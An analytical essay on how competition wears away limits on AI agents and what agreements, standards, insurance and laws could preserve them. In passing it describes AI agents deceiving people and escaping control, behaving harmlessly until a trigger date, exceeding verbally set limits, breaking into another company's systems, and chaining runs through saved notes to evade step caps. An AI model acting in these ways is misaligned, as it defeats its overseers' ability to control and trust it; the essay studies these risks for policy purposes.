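Automation seems to have spread among Meta's advertisers more through platform power than through rivalry. Marketing Brew reports that Meta often opts advertisers in to automated features whether they want them or not. Hayley Owen of the agency Deutsch compared finding the new settings to a game of Whac-A-Mole. If rivalry were the main cause, advertisers would mostly turn the features on themselves, soon after their competitors did. A changed default affects every advertiser that never checks its settings, as changed approval settings did for users of coding agents. The early bidding robots fit the competition argument better, because advertisers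 turned them on to outbid each other, although Overture supplied some of them. The two causes also reinforce each other, because an advertiser that left Meta in protest would leave its customers there for its rivals to reach.

### Controls that came back

Advertisers have recovered some control, mostly because the platforms chose to give it back. Meta told Marketing Brew that in March 2026 it began saving an advertiser's decision to opt out of its automated creative tools, so new campaigns no longer turned them back on. According to *Meta*, a Greek trade report from advertising.gr, the company also planned to let advertisers define a "brand memory" to guide its AI-generated ads. In 2025 Google let all advertisers using Performance Max list searches on which their ads should not appear. Advertisers can use these controls to exclude options or guide the software, but the software still makes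 the choice.

In his September 2025 remedies decision, the judge in the Google case declined to make the company restore strict exact matching for keywords, but he did require it to disclose important changes to its ad auctions.

Some limits may last because advertisers have their own reasons to keep them. Marketing Brew reported that most clients of one agency were worried about the legal risks of using AI-generated images without disclosure, and that the agency's founder saw much hesitation about using generative AI to make ads. If an image breaks the law, much of the loss falls on the brand that used it. The spending cap has also survived every change so far, from the maximum bid in Overture's robot to the campaign budget in Advantage+. But it now covers the whole campaign, and the agent may decide how much to pay for any one customer.

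## Standards, agreements and insurance without a law

In share trading, the SEC made every broker run the same checks, and in search advertising the companies that owned the auctions could change the rules for everyone. Nobody can impose rules on both Alder and Birch in this way. If competition pushes them to loosen their agents' limits, they could promise each other not to, or adopt a standard and let customers check that they meet it. An insurer or the threat of a lawsuit might also make loosening the limits too expensive.

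### When a promise is enough

Whether a promise works depends on what a shop gains by breaking it. Suppose each shop earns £10,000 a month while both keep their agents' limits. A shop that loosens alone earns £12,000 and leaves the other with £4,000. If both loosen, each earns £6,000. In thousands of pounds, with Alder's profit first:

| | Birch keeps its limits | Birch loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its limits | 10, 10 | 4, 12 |
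| Alder loosens | 12, 4 | 6, 6 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one between owners choosing their agents' mandates. Alder earns £2,000 more by loosening its limits, whatever Birch does, so loosening is its best choice even if it fully trusts Birch's promise. A £3,000 penalty for breaking the promise would make keeping the limits the better choice, but only if the chance of getting caught were above two-thirds.

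Now suppose that loosening alone brings in only £8,000, perhaps because some customers avoid a shop whose agent runs unsupervised:

| | Birch keeps its limits | Birch loosens |
|---|---|---|
| Alder keeps its limits | 10, 10 | 4, 8 |
| Alder loosens | 8, 4 | 6, 6 |

Game theorists call this an assurance game. Alder does best to keep its limits if Birch keeps its own (10 versus 8) and to loosen them if Birch loosens (6 versus 4). Keeping the limits is the better choice if Alder thinks Birch is more than 50% likely to do the same. A believable promise can therefore be enough to keep the limits in place, because a shop that trusts its rival has no reason to cheat.

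Repetition makes even the prisoner's dilemma easier to solve. Suppose Alder would respond to a breach by loosening its own limits for good. Birch then gains £2,000 a month until Alder notices and loses £4,000 a month afterwards. If there is a 10% chance each month that the rivalry ends for some other reason, cheating pays only if Alder takes eleven months or longer to notice. Promises about approval gates are hard to police because Alder might never find out that Birch's manager had stopped approving orders, whereas it would spot a price cut within minutes.

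### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, applied this kind of reasoning to AI developers. They argued that developers might spend less on safety than they would like because each fears falling behind, and they identified five conditions that make cooperation more likely. The table applies these conditions to the assurance game above, changing one payoff at a time by £1,000.

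| Condition | Change in the example | How sure of Birch Alder must be |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Alder has more reason to expect Birch to keep its limits | Still 50%, but easier to reach |
| Shared upside | If both keep their limits, each earns 11 instead of 10 | 40% |
| Low exposure | A shop that keeps its limits alone earns 5 instead of 4 | 33% |
| Low advantage | A shop that loosens alone earns 7 instead of 8 | 40% |
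| Shared downside | If both loosen, each earns 5 instead of 6 | 33% |

A larger shared downside, meaning a worse result when every firm loosens its limits, makes cooperation easier. A firm that expects a scandal to hurt its whole industry has more reason to hold back. In the prisoner's dilemma, none of these £1,000 changes would be enough, because a firm would still earn more by loosening alone than by keeping the limits along with the others.

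Askell and colleagues also asked why drug companies, for example, don't race to the bottom on safety. They thought the most plausible explanation was that regulation, self-regulation, liability and customers make those companies pay for more of the harm they cause. They expected these pressures to be weaker for AI, because buyers can't easily judge how safe a system is and much of the harm falls on other people. But they acknowledged that their analysis assumes a real advantage in being first, and that late entrants may often do better than pioneers. Real firms can also break an agreement without meaning to, or disagree about whether anyone has broken it.

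The record of self-regulation in other industries is mixed. Askell and colleagues compared Responsible Care, a programme in the US chemical industry, with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects nuclear plants and spreads good practice. Scholars generally consider the nuclear body more successful. One possible reason is its agreement with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can monitor the programme and impose serious penalties. If so, industry cooperation succeeded there partly because a regulator could enforce it.

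### What AI developers have promised

Developers have made more public promises than deployers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) are voluntary policies on catastrophic risks. In July 2026, employees of leading AI companies called for slower progress in a letter titled "Pacing the Frontier". On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in an essay: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed to the first, and OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. On 29 September, six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence.

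| Promise | Who made it | What it commits them to | Who checks | Limits on agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Anthropic | Regular risk reports, and delays to some models depending on what rivals do | Outside reviewers in some cases, but Anthropic judges when to delay | Recommends limits on AI that developers use internally |
| OpenAI's framework | OpenAI | Safeguards for models with dangerous abilities, which it may adjust if a rival lacks them | An internal group advises OpenAI's leaders | Treats long-range autonomy as a research topic, with no cap on how long customers' agents run |
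| "Pacing the Frontier" | Employees, who can't bind their companies | Nothing | Nobody | None |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Giving outsiders access much like an employee's | The evaluators | None, though evaluators could see how the companies run their own agents |
| White House Accord | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Internal controls, a team to test them, an outside auditor and a board committee | The auditor and the committee | Models must not hack or enter systems in unintended ways |

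Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pausing development if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Version 3.0 dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The new policy describes a collective action problem, in which a careful developer that paused alone would leave the least careful ones to set the pace.

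People disagreed about how much had changed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum post written in a personal capacity, pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals didn't adopt similar ones. A commenter on another copy of the post called the move from an unconditional promise to a conditional one "massive". A conditional promise isn't necessarily worse, because it gives rivals a reason to pause too, whereas they benefit from an unconditional pause even if they don't join it.

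However, version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, from July 2026, sets demanding conditions for delaying a model. They cover "highly capable" models, such as one that could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost. Anthropic will delay such a model if it has a clear lead and can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that argument and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. If four competitors each had an independent 80% chance of meeting this standard, the chance that all four did would be 41%. The policy doesn't promise a delay in a close race against a rival with weak safeguards, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

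OpenAI's framework allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, announce the change, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also stay more protective than the rival. The last condition would still let OpenAI lower its safeguards almost to the rival's level, and only its own judgement about overall risk would stop it sooner.

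Altman's quick agreement to embedded evaluators fits the conditions for cooperation, because a company gives up little by letting evaluators in, even if its rivals refuse. A company that slowed development alone could lose customers and staff. Altman's pledge is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI would slow down if its rivals did, though evaluators could make a slowdown more likely by giving rivals more reason to trust each other.

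The White House Accord isn't legally enforceable. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reported that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the Accord sets up no common auditor or testing method. Its clause on hacking concerns whether a model stays within its limits, but a deployer can set those limits as wide as it likes. Alder could give its agent the whole company bank account and let it run for a year without conflicting with the Accord.

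Anthropic's policy comes closer to limiting scope, but mostly as advice. It recommends that the whole industry consider restricting and monitoring what an AI system does when its developer relies on it heavily and it has wide access to sensitive assets. At the same threshold, Anthropic itself plans to report on its models' abilities, its monitoring and the overall risk.

An essay in War on the Rocks called the new promises "performative restraint" because the companies keep most of the power to decide what counts as safe. It cited the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in developing powerful AI, a pause that never happened. It also credited OpenAI with disclosing the Hugging Face breach and letting outside groups investigate, but noted that OpenAI chose the period they examined and supplied much of the data. An embedded evaluator might avoid that problem if it could choose what to examine.

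### When an agreement looks like a cartel

Amodei's proposal that rivals coordinate their pace raises problems under competition law. The Sherman Act, the main US competition statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between rivals by their effects but condemn some kinds, such as price-fixing, outright. The law firm Holland & Knight warned in *AI Pacing Agreements* that a joint slowdown could count as an agreement to restrict output or slow innovation, and that existing protections for joint research would cover it only partly.

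*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reported that Amodei therefore asked for a waiver that would let competing laboratories discuss joint limits on pace. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, was suspicious of companies that seek both regulation and an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quoted him as saying they wanted "barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies would write the rules.

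The leading companies have a commercial interest in slowing their challengers. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cited an estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If that estimate is right, a pause of more than four months by the leading companies could let outsiders catch up, unless the outsiders' progress depended on the leaders'. An agreement among a few leaders would therefore be fragile, and its members would have reason to want a law that also bound everyone else.

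Rivals can already cooperate on some safety matters. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reported that US regulators said in 2014 that sharing technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to break competition law. Their statement doesn't settle whether rivals may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. OpenAI said it needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. The same report described a proposal by two senators to exempt from competition law the sharing of information about threats such as loss of control over AI systems and cyberattacks. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators tried to attach an exemption to defence legislation. As described, the proposal would let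 companies warn each other of dangers but not agree to slow down.

Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported that by early October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broader antitrust exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, opposed an exemption but welcomed official guidance. The Department of Justice can, for example, tell companies in advance whether it would likely challenge a planned arrangement. One expert doubted that regulators are allowed to weigh safety benefits against lost competition, citing a 1978 Supreme Court decision. In that case, a society of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding as a protection for public safety, and the court rejected the defence.

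An earlier paper also called *AI & Antitrust* (Hua and Belfield, 2021) examined ways AI companies might cooperate and found that some could conflict with competition law unless the companies designed them carefully. In Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge similarly said the companies would have done better to talk about developing joint safety protocols, with slower releases as a side effect, than about slowing down. Clubic also noted that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean exhaust gases beyond what the law required. That agreement held back a public benefit, so an agreement described as technical cooperation can still do harm.

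For deployers, agreeing to keep a limit carries the most legal risk where competition wears limits away fastest. If Alder and Birch agreed that their pricing agents would change prices only at nine each morning, they would end a costly race and restore a useful pause, but they would also be competitors agreeing on how to set prices. An agreement to keep requiring a manager's approval for large purchase orders would be much easier to defend, but the shops are under less pressure to drop that requirement.

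### Standards that someone can check

Rivals can adopt a common technical standard without agreeing on prices or output. For agents, the useful standards cover identity, permissions and records. Suppose Alder's agent is about to pay a supplier. A digital credential shows the bank which agent is making the request and which company is responsible for it. A separate permission, which the bank can verify, allows payments to twelve named suppliers, up to £5,000 each and £20,000 in total, until Friday. A log that Alder can't secretly edit then records what happened.

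If the agent tries to pay a thirteenth supplier, the bank refuses, whatever instructions the agent has received. The list and the amounts are scope limits, and the Friday expiry is a modest horizon limit. Alder could still issue a broader permission or renew the old one every week, but the bank would have a record. A rival or customer couldn't see that record without a right to inspect it.

Reid and colleagues distinguish three settings by how much governance the agents share. A single organisation can impose limits on all of its own agents. Organisations that share a platform need to agree on rules, and on the open internet no authority governs every agent. Reid and colleagues list standards for agent identity among the things still missing. A shop can restrict its own buying agent without such standards, but a supplier that receives an order from an unknown agent has little way to tell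 whose limits apply.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agent standards in 2026, including work on identity and authorisation. Industry groups are also developing shared technology. In December 2025 the Linux Foundation, which hosts common software projects, formed the Agentic AI Foundation around tools that include Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect AI systems to outside software and data. Such standards don't necessarily preserve limits, because making it easier to connect an agent to a new tool can also make it easier to widen the agent's scope.

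A safety standard is worth paying for only if somebody can check that sellers meet it. Suppose an approval gate costs a company that sells agents £8 a month per customer, and customers would pay £20 a month more for an agent they knew had one. If they can't tell, any seller can claim to have a gate, so the honest seller spends £8 and can't charge more. If a trusted certificate costs another £3, the honest seller spends £11 and can charge up to £20 more.

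The certificate also has to cover what the agent does in use. An inspector who checks the settings once a year would miss a gate that the seller removed the next day, or a file of notes that let the agent follow a month-long plan across hourly runs. Continuous logs would help, as would checks by the bank or another outside party. But even a perfect certificate wouldn't make customers pay for limits that protect only people other than themselves.

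### Making the deployer pay for other people's losses

Liability law can make a deployer pay for harm to strangers. The firm in the earlier example gains $2 million a year by loosening its agent's limits, at a 1% yearly risk of a $450 million failure. If it had to pay for all the damage, its expected loss would be $4.5 million a year, so it would keep the limits even if its rivals loosened theirs. In an assurance game, liability lowers both the advantage of loosening alone and the profit when everyone loosens.

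The threat has become more concrete since the summer's incidents. ITWeb reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had subpoenaed OpenAI and believes developers can be liable for cyberattacks by their models. But Askell and colleagues pointed out that it can be unclear who should pay for damage by an autonomous system. Some harms, such as a general loss of trust in online information, are also too diffuse to trace to any one company. For agents, the developer, the deployer and the user might each blame the others. Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*, advised companies to consider restricting AI systems' permissions and to have a way to suspend them. These measures would probably also help companies defend against a claim.

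Insurance turns a rare, enormous loss into a yearly premium, which managers are less likely to ignore. It can preserve limits only if the premium depends on whether a firm keeps them. If an insurer charges every firm the same, the firm in the example can loosen its limits, gain $2 million and leave the insurer to cover the loss. If the insurer instead takes $4.5 million off the premium of a firm that proves it has kept its limits, the firm is $2.5 million better off keeping them. A yearly audit costing $500,000 would still be worthwhile.

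Some insurers have preferred to avoid the risk. They have little claims history to base prices on, and a failure in one developer's model could bring claims from thousands of firms at once. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability cover from January 2026. An exclusion puts the loss back on the deployer, which gives a firm that can afford to pay for it a stronger reason to be careful. But it also removes an outsider with a financial reason to inspect the agent.

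A specialist market for insuring AI agents has started to appear. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, has published a standard for agents called AIUC-1 and links insurance to audits against it. This could reward firms for keeping limits on their agents without any agreement between rivals. But insurers compete too, and one that checked firms less carefully might win customers until the claims came in. ITWeb cited a forecast by the research firm Gartner that by 2029 at least 70% of organisations using agents in their operations will have had a significant service, security or cost incident, partly because of inadequate controls. If the forecast is right, insurers will soon have more data, and cover for careless firms will be expensive.

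Neither liability nor voluntary insurance does much to restrain a firm that can't pay for the losses it causes. If the firm in the example had only $100 million, it could lose no more than that in a failure, so loosening its limits would cost it at most $1 million a year on average and still gain it $2 million. Full insurance would cost at least $4.5 million a year, mostly to cover losses that no court could recover from the firm, so it would have little reason to buy any.

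## Rules that bind every deployer

A law can bind a firm that refuses to join an agreement, or one too poor to pay for the damage it might cause. If every firm has to keep an approval gate, no firm loses customers by keeping one. The Market Access Rule worked this way for US brokers. But a rule removes the advantage of loosening limits only if it covers what the firms compete on, breaches are detected, and firms outside its reach can't take the market.

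### Coverage, detection and reach

Suppose a new law requires every shop to have a manager approve orders above £5,000. The law may prevent some bad orders, but it doesn't cover price changes. Alder and Birch compete mainly on price, so their agents would still change prices faster and faster.

Suppose a shop would save £2,000 a month, or £24,000 a year, by secretly dropping the approvals. A £100,000 fine deters it only if the yearly chance of detection is above 24%. If inspectors can visit only 2% of shops a year, the fine has to exceed £1.2 million, which is more than many shops own. Criminal penalties could reach managers whose firms can't pay, and Arthur Goldstuck of the research company World Wide Worx told ITWeb that only consequences like jail time would work. A milder remedy is to require banks to report every large order that lacks an approval. Detection would then be close to certain,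 and a £25,000 fine would be enough.

Finally, a third shop, Cedar, could sell kettles from a country without the law. The approvals add £1 to the cost of each kettle sold by Alder and Birch. If delivery costs Cedar £3 more per kettle, Alder and Birch can still undercut it. If delivery costs Cedar only 50p more, customers will gradually switch to it, and the approval gate will disappear from most of the market although nobody has broken the law. Software costs almost nothing to deliver, so a rule for companies that sell agents has to apply wherever the customer is.

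Researchers have proposed several kinds of rule for AI agents, and legislators have adopted others. They differ a great deal on these tests:

| Rule | What it restricts | Does it cover what deployers compete on? | How would a breach come to light? | Who is out of reach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on very capable long-term planners | What developers may build | Only at the top of the range | Through the computing used in training | Developers in countries without the ban |
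| Ban on fully autonomous agents | Scope: running code the agent wrote, beyond preset constraints | Partly, for coding agents | With difficulty, because constraints are private settings | Developers in countries without the ban |
| Cap on consecutive unsupervised actions | Run length | Yes, where approvals cost time or wages | Through logs, unless agents chain short runs | Deployers in countries without the cap |
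| EU duty of human oversight | Neither scope nor run length | Hardly | Through inspections and incident reports | Agents outside the "high-risk" categories |
| California and New York laws | Neither | No | Through what developers disclose | Deployers and smaller developers |

### Banning a class of agent

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes the strictest of these rules. It would bar developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, which would plan over long periods far better than people can. Governments would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. Such agents could have an incentive to deceive people and escape their control, and the paper argues that testing a sufficiently capable one is unlikely to uncover this.

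A ban like this keeps the agents it covers off the market, so Alder can't lose business to a rival that uses one. Few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so a regulator would have far fewer firms to watch than if it inspected every deployer. But an agent that plans a month's kettle orders is nowhere near the ban's threshold, so competition could still wear away spending caps and approval gates on ordinary agents.

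Breaches are hard to detect because a planning ability isn't visible from outside. Cohen and colleagues would treat a system as dangerous if its developer used enough resources to make the dangerous abilities possible. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, points out that the only specific measure they offer is the amount of computing used in training. The EU's AI Act relies on the same measure, presuming that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of calculations by multiplying six by the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and by the number of tokens (pieces of text) in the training data. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives almost 4 × 10²⁵.

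Osogami, a researcher at IBM, objects that agents now get much of their reasoning ability from the computing they use while they work. Suppose an agent solves a problem in 10% of its attempts and can recognise a correct solution. With 20 independent attempts, it has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once, without further training. More attempts also increase the danger. If each attempt has a 1% chance of finding a forbidden shortcut, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 100 attempts will find one. A threshold based on training does not account for either effect.

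In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) propose a limit on scope. They worked at Hugging Face, whose systems OpenAI's agents later broke into. Their five-level scale ranks systems by how much the AI model controls. At the lowest level, the model has no effect on what the program does next. At the fourth, which includes Alder's purchasing agent, people decide which functions exist, and the model chooses which to use, when and how. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code beyond preset constraints, and Mitchell and colleagues think developers should not build such systems.

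They base their case on a review of products and earlier research, sorted by ethical values such as safety, privacy and accuracy. They don't measure how much the risk rises at each level of autonomy. They acknowledge that more autonomous agents can be more useful, for instance by helping a blind person on a busy staircase, but they think agents that leave people some control offer a better trade-off.

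If the proposal became law, its effect would depend on what counts as a constraint. Claude Code writes and runs its own code, but in auto mode a classifier can block its commands. If any filter of this kind counts, the ban would affect almost nobody, and developers could weaken their filters without breaking it. If only a fixed list of permitted commands counts, the ban would outlaw one of the most widely used kinds of agent. Under either reading, Alder could still give its fourth-level agent access to the whole company bank account.

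### Counting an agent's steps

Osogami's proposal comes closest to putting a horizon limit into law. He would regulate how many actions an agent takes in a row without human involvement. He assumes that developers can find and remove individual actions that are harmful in ordinary circumstances, so the danger comes from long sequences. In his view, a few actions together are not much riskier than one, but nobody can be confident that thousands or millions of actions are safe when an agent has chosen them to work together.

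The cap would rise with experience. In the simplest version, if people know that sequences of up to *T* − 1 actions carry very low risk, agents may take *T*. This has a practical advantage over rules that depend on the state of the world, because agents can record their own actions but nobody can observe everything those actions affect. A modest cap wouldn't disrupt most businesses, since most of the agents in Pan and colleagues' survey already took ten steps or fewer before a person had to intervene.

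It is less clear how experience could show that sequences of a given length are safe. To be 95% sure that fewer than one sequence in a million ends in disaster, people would need to see about 3 million sequences without one. If agents around the world ran a million sequences a day, each one-step increase in the cap would take three days, and raising it from 10 to 1,000 would take about eight years. At that rate of use, a one-in-a-million risk would still mean an average of one disaster a day. For disasters as grave as those Osogami has in mind, no realistic number of clean runs would be enough. He also warns that an agent might behave harmlessly until a particular date, in which case its clean record would not show that it was safe.

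A law would also have to define a step. An agent that writes a program with a thousand operations and then runs it has arguably taken two steps. A cap would therefore work better alongside something like Mitchell and colleagues' restriction on self-written code. Defining a run is no easier. Osogami notes that one run can store its results for another, and a different agent may pick them up without knowing where they came from. He raises this as an objection to limits on computing, but it applies equally to his own cap, since Birch's hourly agents could link their runs by leaving notes.

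The law could close that gap by counting steps across all runs that share notes or a goal, and by resetting the count only after a person has reviewed the work. But a shop's prices today always depend partly on what its agent did yesterday, so under a strict reading, the count would include everything the agent has ever done. A tired manager could also approve the work without checking it. Under a cap of ten steps, a 1,000-step job needs 99 approvals, which take about 33 minutes at 20 seconds each.

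### The EU's duty of human oversight

The EU's AI Act already requires human oversight, but only of AI systems that it classes as high-risk. These are mainly systems for use in eight listed areas, such as education, employment and the courts, and safety components of regulated products. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, to design them so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, notice malfunctions, override its output and halt it with a "stop" button or something similar.

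Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and suspend it if a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights appears. Neither article limits what an agent may do or how long it may run. A hiring agent could screen applicants for a year without a break, provided a trained employee was monitoring it and could stop it.

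Providers must build in ways to oversee a system or tell deployers what measures to take, but Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, read the law as not requiring deployers to carry those measures out. That reading may be slightly too strong, because they also write that the duty to follow instructions doesn't "clearly extend" to complex oversight arrangements, which leaves room for a court to decide that it does. If they are right, competition between deployers could wear away human oversight without anyone breaking the law.

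Selling kettles isn't one of the listed areas, so the oversight duties probably wouldn't apply to Alder's agent. General-purpose agents are harder to classify. Under draft guidelines from the European Commission in May 2026, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider rules out high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms. A bare disclaimer isn't enough if such uses are foreseeable. This could give developers a reason to prevent their agents from doing certain kinds of work, which would in effect limit their scope. But classification is difficult in practice, and experts in one study couldn't settle the category of nearly 40% of 106 uses of AI.

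In June 2026 the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Delays in writing the technical standards were a major reason. So at the end of 2026, no company could yet be in breach of these two articles.

National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules once those rules apply. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, as well as systems built on them by the same company. The authorities will be able to inspect premises without notice, demand documents and in some cases source code, take a product off the market and impose fines. But providers will mostly assess their own compliance before they sell a system, and ordinary citizens can't sue under the Act itself.

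The AI Office's staffing may matter more than its powers. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it had 125 employees across six units in late 2025 and was aiming for 140. The experts who led the drafting of its code for general-purpose models wanted 100 in the safety unit alone. METR, which mainly tests for risks from agents, had 30 employees and offered technical staff $200,000 to $340,000, while the AI Office paid $52,000 to $109,000 for senior technical posts. With few inspectors, the office would need large fines to deter violations.

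### Rules for developers

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which those experts drafted, is the EU's most detailed guidance on models that might power agents. Developers of the most advanced models can use it to show that they comply with the Act, or they can comply in another way. By mid-2026, 24 developers had signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but not Meta. Signatories must assess risks such as loss of control and test models with the tools an agent would use. If they find the risk unacceptable, they must restrict the model or withhold it.

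The code could therefore stop a dangerous model from reaching any deployer, but it contains little about limits on agents built from acceptable models. It lists safeguards for agents, such as ways of identifying them, but leaves each developer to judge which are suitable. Gardhouse and colleagues found nothing specific in it on emergency stops. If developers compete by offering fewer interruptions, the code gives them little reason to stop doing so.

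Two US state laws also leave deployers unregulated. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, impose extra duties on large developers. Regulators therefore don't have to sort every use of AI into a risk category. But Gardhouse and colleagues note that a smaller company could build or deploy a highly capable agent without being covered by either law. Alder, which builds no models, could remove every limit on its agent without breaking either one.

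Disclosure may be enough to deal with competition in an assurance game, but in a prisoner's dilemma it only shows a firm how far its rivals have gone. A law that made firms publish their agents' commercial objectives could even encourage aggressive mandates, because in the duopoly described earlier such mandates were profitable only if the rival could see them. The state laws don't require firms to publish these objectives, but a future law might.

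The federal government has moved away from binding rules. President Biden's order of October 2023 focused on the computing power used to train models, as the EU does, but President Trump later repealed it. ITWeb reported that by early October 2026 Trump had rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and introduced a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models. The White House Accord is also voluntary. More than 20 state attorneys general have urgently asked Congress to regulate large AI models. Even if Congress did, the law might not restrict deployers' settings.

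### Why existing law fits agents badly

Most legal rules for acting on someone else's behalf assume that a human is doing the acting. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) examines the three usual ways to control such a person: incentives, monitoring and penalties. A share of the profits or a fine can influence an employee who wants money, but software has no such motive unless someone builds it in, which would create a conflict of interest between the agent and its owner. Kolt adds that AI agents often fail because they lack competence, which incentives can't fix.

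Anthropic's experiment with a small office shop, which Gardhouse and colleagues describe, is an example of such incompetence. The company's Claude model stocked the shop, set prices and found suppliers, but it sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked. A later version, with a second AI agent as its "chief executive", did much better in Anthropic's offices, but at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. A regulator that approved the system after watching it at Anthropic would have learned little about how it would do at the Journal. Rules that apply before a product goes on sale therefore can't replace limits that the deployer sets and maintains.

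Monitoring has a different problem, which is that agents work faster than people can follow. Firms also often buy agents because they do the work better or more cheaply than staff. Kolt concludes that heavy human oversight is impractical and undermines the purpose of using agents. If an agent saves Alder £1,000 a month in wages but checking it takes £1,000 of staff time, Alder gains nothing.

That helps explain why firms drop oversight when they are free to do so. If a law imposed the same checks on Birch, the cost would fall on both shops and probably on their customers, and some firms might give up using agents. But if outsiders bear most of the harm from failures, Alder and Birch would both gain by lobbying together to weaken or repeal the law.

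Kolt sees some promise in using AI to monitor AI, as Claude Code's classifier does, though the monitor can fail too. He also points out that agents can keep much more detailed records of their work than people do. Kolt helped to write all three of these works on regulating agents, so their agreement carries less weight than agreement among three independent studies would. Tech Policy Press' *AI Agents* supports giving each agent an identifier, an idea that he and other researchers proposed. If Birch's ten narrow agents all carried Birch's identifier, an inspector could add up their spending.

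In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the alarm about AI agents is overdone. They argue that an AI agent is software that generally acts through the interfaces of other companies' software, which can limit what it does. If an agent tried to order a thousand pizzas, as critics worry it might, the restaurant's ordering system could refuse. Desai and Riedl would also train agents to respect duties that the law already imposes on human agents, such as loyalty and avoiding conflicts of interest. They believe these methods, together with existing law, can manage the risks.

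Their argument about interfaces is the stronger one, because an outside company's refusal holds even if the deployer changes its own settings. US banks have limited personal agents this way. But a company designs its interface to protect itself. A supplier has little reason to refuse an order for 400 kettles that Alder can pay for but doesn't need, and if it rejects unusual orders, it may lose them to a supplier that doesn't. Training is less reliable, at least for now. In about a fifth of runs in Zhang and colleagues' tests, agents exceeded limits that were set only in words.

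*Law-Following AI* goes further than Desai and Riedl and proposes that the law place duties on agents themselves, about as broad as those on people, and require developers to build agents that rigorously obey them. If this worked, no firm could gain a competitive advantage by using Hendrycks's agent that is told only to avoid getting caught, because it would be an illegal product. The proposal would do less for the limits that Alder and Birch care about, since raising a spending cap to £50,000 breaks no law.

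### What a rule costs, and who pays

A binding rule also stops some loosening that would have done more good than harm. RAND's simulations give a rough sense of how much growth a very broad ban might prevent. In them, a world limited to AI tools grew more slowly than a world of agents, although RAND assumed that the agents were safe. In the earlier example of a single limit, loosening gained a firm $2 million a year and risked a failure costing $450 million in total. If the whole gain was a real saving, a law against loosening is worthwhile only if the yearly chance of failure is above about 0.44%.

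A regulator may not know which side of that line it is on. Ten years without a failure are nearly as likely at a 1% yearly risk as at a 0.4% one, so a firm's clean record would do little to distinguish them. When a failure can't be undone, it seems reasonable to demand more evidence before loosening limits than before tightening them, since a government can repeal an unnecessary rule. This argument is weaker for agents whose worst mistake can be reversed, such as ordering too much stock.

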